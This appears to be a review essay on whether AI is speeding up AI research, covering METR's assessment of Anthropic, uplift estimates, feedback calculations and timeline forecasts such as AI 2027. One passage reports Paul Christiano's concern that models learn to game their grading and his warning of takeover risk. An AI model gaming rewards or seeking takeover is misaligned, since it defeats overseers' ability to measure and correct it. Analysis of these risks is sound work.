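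In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a higher uplift of about 4 times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It thought the results provided little evidence about risk because of the sample size, the wording and people's poor record at answering such questions.

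### What the companies count

Companies can instead count the work that AI does. Anthropic says AI was writing over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, but this figure doesn't measure how much human supervision the AI needed. Chan and colleagues cite a more informative measure from Anthropic, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

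That is a very fast rise, but handing over 26% of the work would alone make a project at most 1.35 times as fast, not twice as fast. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would still take 74% as long, because people would do the rest as before. Any further gain has to come from AI's help with the other 74%.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Some of those lines are padding. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI, and correcting for that would leave a three- to sevenfold rise. Coding is also only part of the job, so an engineer who used to spend half her time on it and now does it eight times as fast finishes a project only 1.8 times as fast if nothing else changes.

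OpenAI's best evidence is how it uses its own chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 report that the share of research compute spent on running coding models inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been 1% or less at the start, so the multiple sounds more dramatic than the change in the budget. Still, OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth the chips they take away from experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI and Google also report using AI in nearly all their technical work, but this doesn't show how much faster they work.

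### Choosing what to try

Faster coding helps less if people still have to decide which experiments to run on the available chips. If chips limit research, a researcher who can reach the same result with fewer experiments helps as much as extra chips would.

The evidence on AI's judgement is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI is sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-written research ideas compared well with people's, and another that found AI weak at both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

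Cunningham and colleagues report that in a direct comparison by Anthropic, Mythos Preview's research decisions beat those of human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They also note that models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but still solve few complex debugging problems. A company whose agents could design experiments but not work out why a training run had failed would still need people to diagnose the failure.

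### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

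METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the index to put models that took different tests on one scale, because a single test can't measure years of progress when early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it.

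The index assigns each model a capability, *C*, and each test a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *α*. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the curve that relates scores to capability and difficulty across many models and tests at once gives a value for each capability and difficulty, so two models that took different tests can be compared through the other models and tests that connect them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold. A tenfold increase therefore raises the index by about 15 points, and a one-point rise takes about 17% more compute.

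dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments that replots METR's data, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. METR's main estimate is that this is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which would have been about 15 points a year. Other ways of analysing the data give different answers:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
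| Range across other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. METR would not be surprised if its overall estimate were off and the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

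Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no other change in pace. The unreleased internal models make that harder to believe. dprkay found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well, so part of the apparent doubling could be a one-off gain from moving to a larger kind of model.

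A faster rise in the index doesn't show what caused it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a larger part when it began in late 2025. If the 80% and 1.9 figures are both right, then without AI's help Anthropic would now be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

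Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

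Anthropic probably has reason both to welcome such a finding, because it makes the company look fast, and to resist it, because it could invite regulation. The redactions therefore don't show whether the hidden evidence supports the finding. The 80% deserves less confidence than the 1.9 because the public can't see METR's reasons for it.

METR's finding also covers only tasks with clear answers, and the best models increasingly score close to the maximum on the tests behind the index. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". An AI that doubles the pace of research therefore still works under human direction.

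### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires AI to make researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

First, AI progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software. If training compute grows no faster than before, all the extra progress has to come from software. For total progress to double, software must advance three times as fast if it used to supply half of the total, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to supply two thirds. Cotra allows for some uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI and uses a range of 2 to 3.

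Second, better software comes from both experiments and researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine in the standard way, so progress grows with the square root of each. Without extra chips, labour has to become four times as effective to double software progress and nine times as effective to triple it, so the range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.

Third, ideas get harder to find. A company that does two years' research in one year faces problems it would otherwise have reached a year later, when it would have had more staff and chips. To stay at double speed it needs more and more help from AI, so Cotra raises the estimate for today to about 10 times. That figure refers to researchers doing everything ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers because people in a large team get in one another's way.

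The logic is sound, but small changes to the starting figures greatly change the result. The table repeats the first two steps for three of METR's estimates, on the assumption that AI caused 80% of each acceleration and that software previously accounted for half of all progress.

| Overall pace | Software pace due to AI | Labour uplift if labour counts for two thirds of research | If it counts for half | If it counts for one third |
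|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 times | 3.8 | 6.0 | 15 |
| 2.8 times | 3.9 times | 7.6 | 15 | 58 |

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which is close to the estimate of 10. This is only weak support for the estimate, because people judge their own uplift badly.

The calculation also bears on whether a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion. If labour counted for half of research and was a poor substitute for experiments, with an elasticity (σ) of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software progress, so labour alone could not raise it 2.4 times. Either researchers can work around a shortage of chips better than this assumes, or AI is also getting more out of each experiment, or the true acceleration is smaller than METR's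 main estimate.

### Whether Anthropic was only catching up

After METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024. Across the industry, the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. Anthropic's trend then became about twice as steep in late 2025.

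OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up once, by a similar factor. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models would now be improving about four times as fast as they were before 2024. The coding agents of 2024 weren't good enough to have caused OpenAI's jump, so Anthropic's might be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier.

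This is a good objection, and two of METR's results fit it. Including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4, and METR listed an unusually slow earlier rate at Anthropic as one reason its estimate might be too high. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out the objection, because a company can get more from reinforcement learning by using better methods or moving compute from one stage of training to another.

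METR partly answers this by distinguishing what started the acceleration from what is sustaining it. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance could be keeping it going a year later, when the early gains would otherwise have begun to fade. Cotra reads METR's assessment this way, but METR's reasons for it are redacted.

OpenAI's models offer a way to test the two explanations, because OpenAI also uses agents heavily. If agents are behind Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's models should accelerate a second time. The 100-fold growth in OpenAI's internal use of coding models happened mostly in the first half of 2026, so models that benefited from it may only now be coming out. If OpenAI's trend stays straight through 2027, nostalgebraist's explanation will look much more plausible. For now, AI is probably contributing substantially to Anthropic's pace,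 but the public evidence can't show that it caused most of the acceleration.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

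In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate but less informative than "roughly two" would have been.

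In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. The policy counts expected acceleration, so Anthropic can meet the threshold without agreeing with METR's measurement.

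The estimates rose quickly during the autumn. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz. A later document for its Haiku model gave an estimate of about 1.7 times. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Part of the rise comes from adding newer internal models to the data, so it doesn't mean research sped up by that much in six weeks.

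### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Twice the earlier pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's computing capacity and staff have been growing too, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without that growth. In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback would need to be. They multiplied three numbers:

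returns to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of software progress.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three numbers is above 1. They took the first, the returns to research, to be about 1. They used 6.5 for the last, the response of the index to compute, assuming that better software raises the index just as more compute does. The middle number, the gain in research productivity from each extra point on the index, then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

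To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from 1x to the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported, it grew by about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15% per point, it would have reached more than 9x. Even 9% is probably too high, because the staff probably overestimated their uplift and because speeding up labour by a given factor raises total research effort by less than that factor.

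METR's later assessment does not necessarily overturn this result, although it found faster progress than most people expected and Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift is above the ninefold figure. Anthropic's models have also gained many points on the index since April. If the uplift rose from 4 to 12 times in about six months, as the staff's reports suggest, and the index rose at 29 points a year, the uplift grew by about 8% per point. That is no higher than before, provided that Anthropic's version of the index uses the same scale as Epoch's.

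A doubled pace is also compatible with feedback below the threshold. At 9% per point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56, so each 1% of software progress from more chips and staff leads to a further 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Feedback of that strength could eventually more than double the pace of software progress and then hold it there, instead of accelerating it without limit.

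The 15% threshold is very uncertain because it depends on the estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. With the tenfold estimate, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so even the September figure of 9% would be enough. The threefold estimate fits the index better. Combined with training compute that grows four- to fivefold a year, it predicts a rise of about 17 points a year, close to Anthropic's earlier 15, while the tenfold estimate predicts about 25.

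METR's finding therefore makes strong feedback more likely, but doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. The gain per point may also be rising, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, because each new generation of models can take over more of the research. To track this, they ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic showed METR estimates of how fast its algorithms are improving, then redacted them.

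## Forecasts of when AI could do most work or outpace people

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, one of the best-known groups of AI forecasters moved its forecast dates about a year earlier. The group had previously moved them later, then earlier.

Forecasters can extend a trend, such as METR's time horizon, until it reaches some target, but nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs to replace a programmer. They can simulate AI speeding up its own development, as Davidson and Houlden did, but simulations need numbers that nobody has measured. They can ask AI experts, who may have no practice at forecasting. They can also use a prediction platform such as Metaculus, which lets anyone enter a probability and combines the entries. Platforms can score people on questions that have already resolved, but a forecast about 2040 can't be checked for years.

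### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, an AI company fully automates its coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027.

Most of the AI 2027 team expected the intelligence explosion to come later than in their scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explains that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Others on the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely year, which is consistent with a later median if many later years each have a smaller chance. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

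The group's forecasts now use these milestones on the way to superintelligence:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
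| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work |

The first two definitions depend on which of two losses would hurt a company more, so a company could reach the first milestone and still have good reasons to keep its engineers.

The dates have moved in both directions. A critic known as titotal found mistakes in the original model, and correcting the main one would have delayed the median for superhuman coding by about nine months, according to the group's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the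 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, brings the date forward by about six months on its own if the doubling time stays at four months.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on coding uplift. It estimates how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles and extends that trend to the level an automated coder would provide. Subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI, since an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. The method avoids having to guess the necessary time horizon but relies on uplift estimates, which have often been poor. The forecast dates became slightly earlier.

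The largest change came on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress was about 1.9 times its earlier pace, with AI causing roughly 80% of the increase. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so they concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November.

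All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They compared several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
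|---|---|
| Simulation, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's analysis of it. The February date is the least convincing because it comes from the small fraction of simulated futures in which AI was already this helpful by November. Relying on those futures assumes that the model was right and events were unusual, but the model could be wrong, or METR's estimate could be too high. At the low end of what METR considers plausible, AI's contribution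 would be only about 1.24 times. Requiring the simulation to also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the predicted dates later.

### How AI 2027 compares with events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) checked the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. Measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. Most predictions without numbers were on schedule.

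At 65% of the predicted speed, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. The forecasters expected growth in training compute and human staff to slow, which would push both ranges later unless AI's help with research made up for the slowdown.

These averages combine very different measures. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, noted that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it. Uplift matters most for an intelligence explosion, so the low figure counted seriously against the scenario in early 2026. The November estimate instead supports the scenario, but only if METR is right about how much of Anthropic's acceleration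 comes from AI.

### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the group's model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to one pre-training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's researchers and AI agents can keep looking for better methods during the delay. A run that starts in January can use improvements that weren't available in November. The company does lose six weeks of research help from the new model. If that model made research a purely illustrative 6% faster than the current one does, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about two and a half days.

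Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect, because the wait applies to every generation:

| Measure | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are longer for later milestones because slower early research also postpones the models that would have sped up later research. They are still modest because the company can use its previous model, which is only a little worse, during the wait.

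These figures don't measure the gain in security and alignment that Anthropic wanted, so the delay could reduce risk without changing the date much. But if the model is roughly right, delaying a single training run gains little time.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The 2023 survey covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could outperform humans at every possible task, assuming science continued without major disruption. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

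Survey respondents also estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date is 69 years later than the one for all tasks, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that outperformed people at every task should be able to do every job. Neither question was about when employers would use the machines.

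Perhaps the word "task" made these researchers think of a well-defined test, while "occupation" made them think of a surgeon or teacher with patients, pupils and legal duties. Whatever the reason, at least one of the two dates must be a poor guide to what they believe. Quoting only 2047 or only 2116 makes them seem much more certain than they are.

Turning the answers into a single date also requires choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, averaging them puts the 50% date at 2040, although neither researcher thinks the chance by then is 50%.

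For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about how long this would take and what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies.

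Twenty of the 25 participants considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to accept. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts, including people they had met through an AI safety training programme. The interviews therefore help explain why specialists disagree, but they can't show how common each view is among AI researchers.

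### Experts and superforecasters

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, August 2025) reports a small pilot study with 8 experts on AI or AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines larger training runs with better algorithms, so this would mean AI progressing three times as fast.

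The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would get that good, rather than about how that would affect AI progress.

The experts and superforecasters continued to disagree about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, such as a global disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy use doubling within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI could match people at everything. The superforecasters were divided on that, and expected physical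 barriers and human intervention to prevent the most extreme outcomes.

With so few participants, one or two different answers could change a median considerably. METR also chose experts with experience forecasting AI, who may expect faster progress than other AI researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a larger panel, LEAP, every month. Its members are AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the April and May 2026 survey included questions on when a "rapid AI progress" scenario might arrive. Repeated surveys of the same panel show how people change their minds, and the panel's short-range forecasts can already be checked.

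### Individual forecasts

The earliest dates that individuals forecast mostly depend on feedback in AI research becoming self-sustaining. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if the acceleration compounds, and public evidence doesn't yet show that it does.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the remark that month in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This explains why powerful AI might be dangerous more than why it would arrive within three years. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said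 that superintelligence was closer than expected, but the article includes no date from him.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that if AI kept improving with more computing power for another year or two, it would probably become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He cited more than a decade of evidence for this trend. That evidence makes continued improvement likely, but it doesn't show how capable AI would have to be to fit that description.

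Some forecasters separate what AI could do from what it will do. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 quotes Scott Alexander as giving a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The commenter also attributes to him a central scenario in which AI is actually doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that. The second date matters more to an accountant who wants to know when her job might go.

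Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades is also about adoption. It could still hold if very capable AI arrived soon, but not if firms quickly handed most work over to it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts have recently tended to underestimate how quickly AI's abilities would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts, including Todd's own for LEAP, with about 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less.

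| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
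| AI solving a famous open mathematics problem by about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | A Millennium Prize problem (one of seven with a $1 million prize each) solved in September 2026 |

The solution came less than two years after the researchers made their mathematics forecast, and 28 years earlier than they predicted. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, followed in November. Todd also forecast much slower progress, giving only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

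Todd gives two other reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, the next equal step may take it to 8%, not 6%.

Getting one annual growth rate wrong can make a long forecast badly wrong. According to a comment quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, an older model of Cotra's was close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms improved 30% a year, when the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second.

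Forecasts about replacing workers have more often predicted change too early. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September and counted four as missed. Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 was wrong. The site judged Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 wrong too. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code missed its date, but AI was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026. That fits Todd's view that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

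These records give opposite impressions partly because they cover different predictions. Todd mainly examined predictions about benchmarks and revenue, while the Ledger picks the loudest public claims. Most of the forecasters Todd examined also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster who was right about benchmarks may therefore be no better than others at predicting effects on jobs.

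Forecasters also react strongly to recent news. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because progress that year hadn't been unusually fast and reaching the milestone by then would probably take a trend-breaking breakthrough. Fifteen months later, the AI Futures Project considered the same milestone likely in 2027. Both changes were reasonable responses to new evidence, but they suggest that a few months of fast or slow progress can easily move current forecasts by a year.

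People's interests may also influence their forecasts. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories can see unreleased models, so their view carries some weight. They may also own shares that would gain value if investors believed automation was close. However, they were asking for tools to slow AI down, which is hard to explain as salesmanship. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI development, and early dates make a pause look more urgent. Academics have less at stake in the companies' success, though they can't see as much of what the companies have built.
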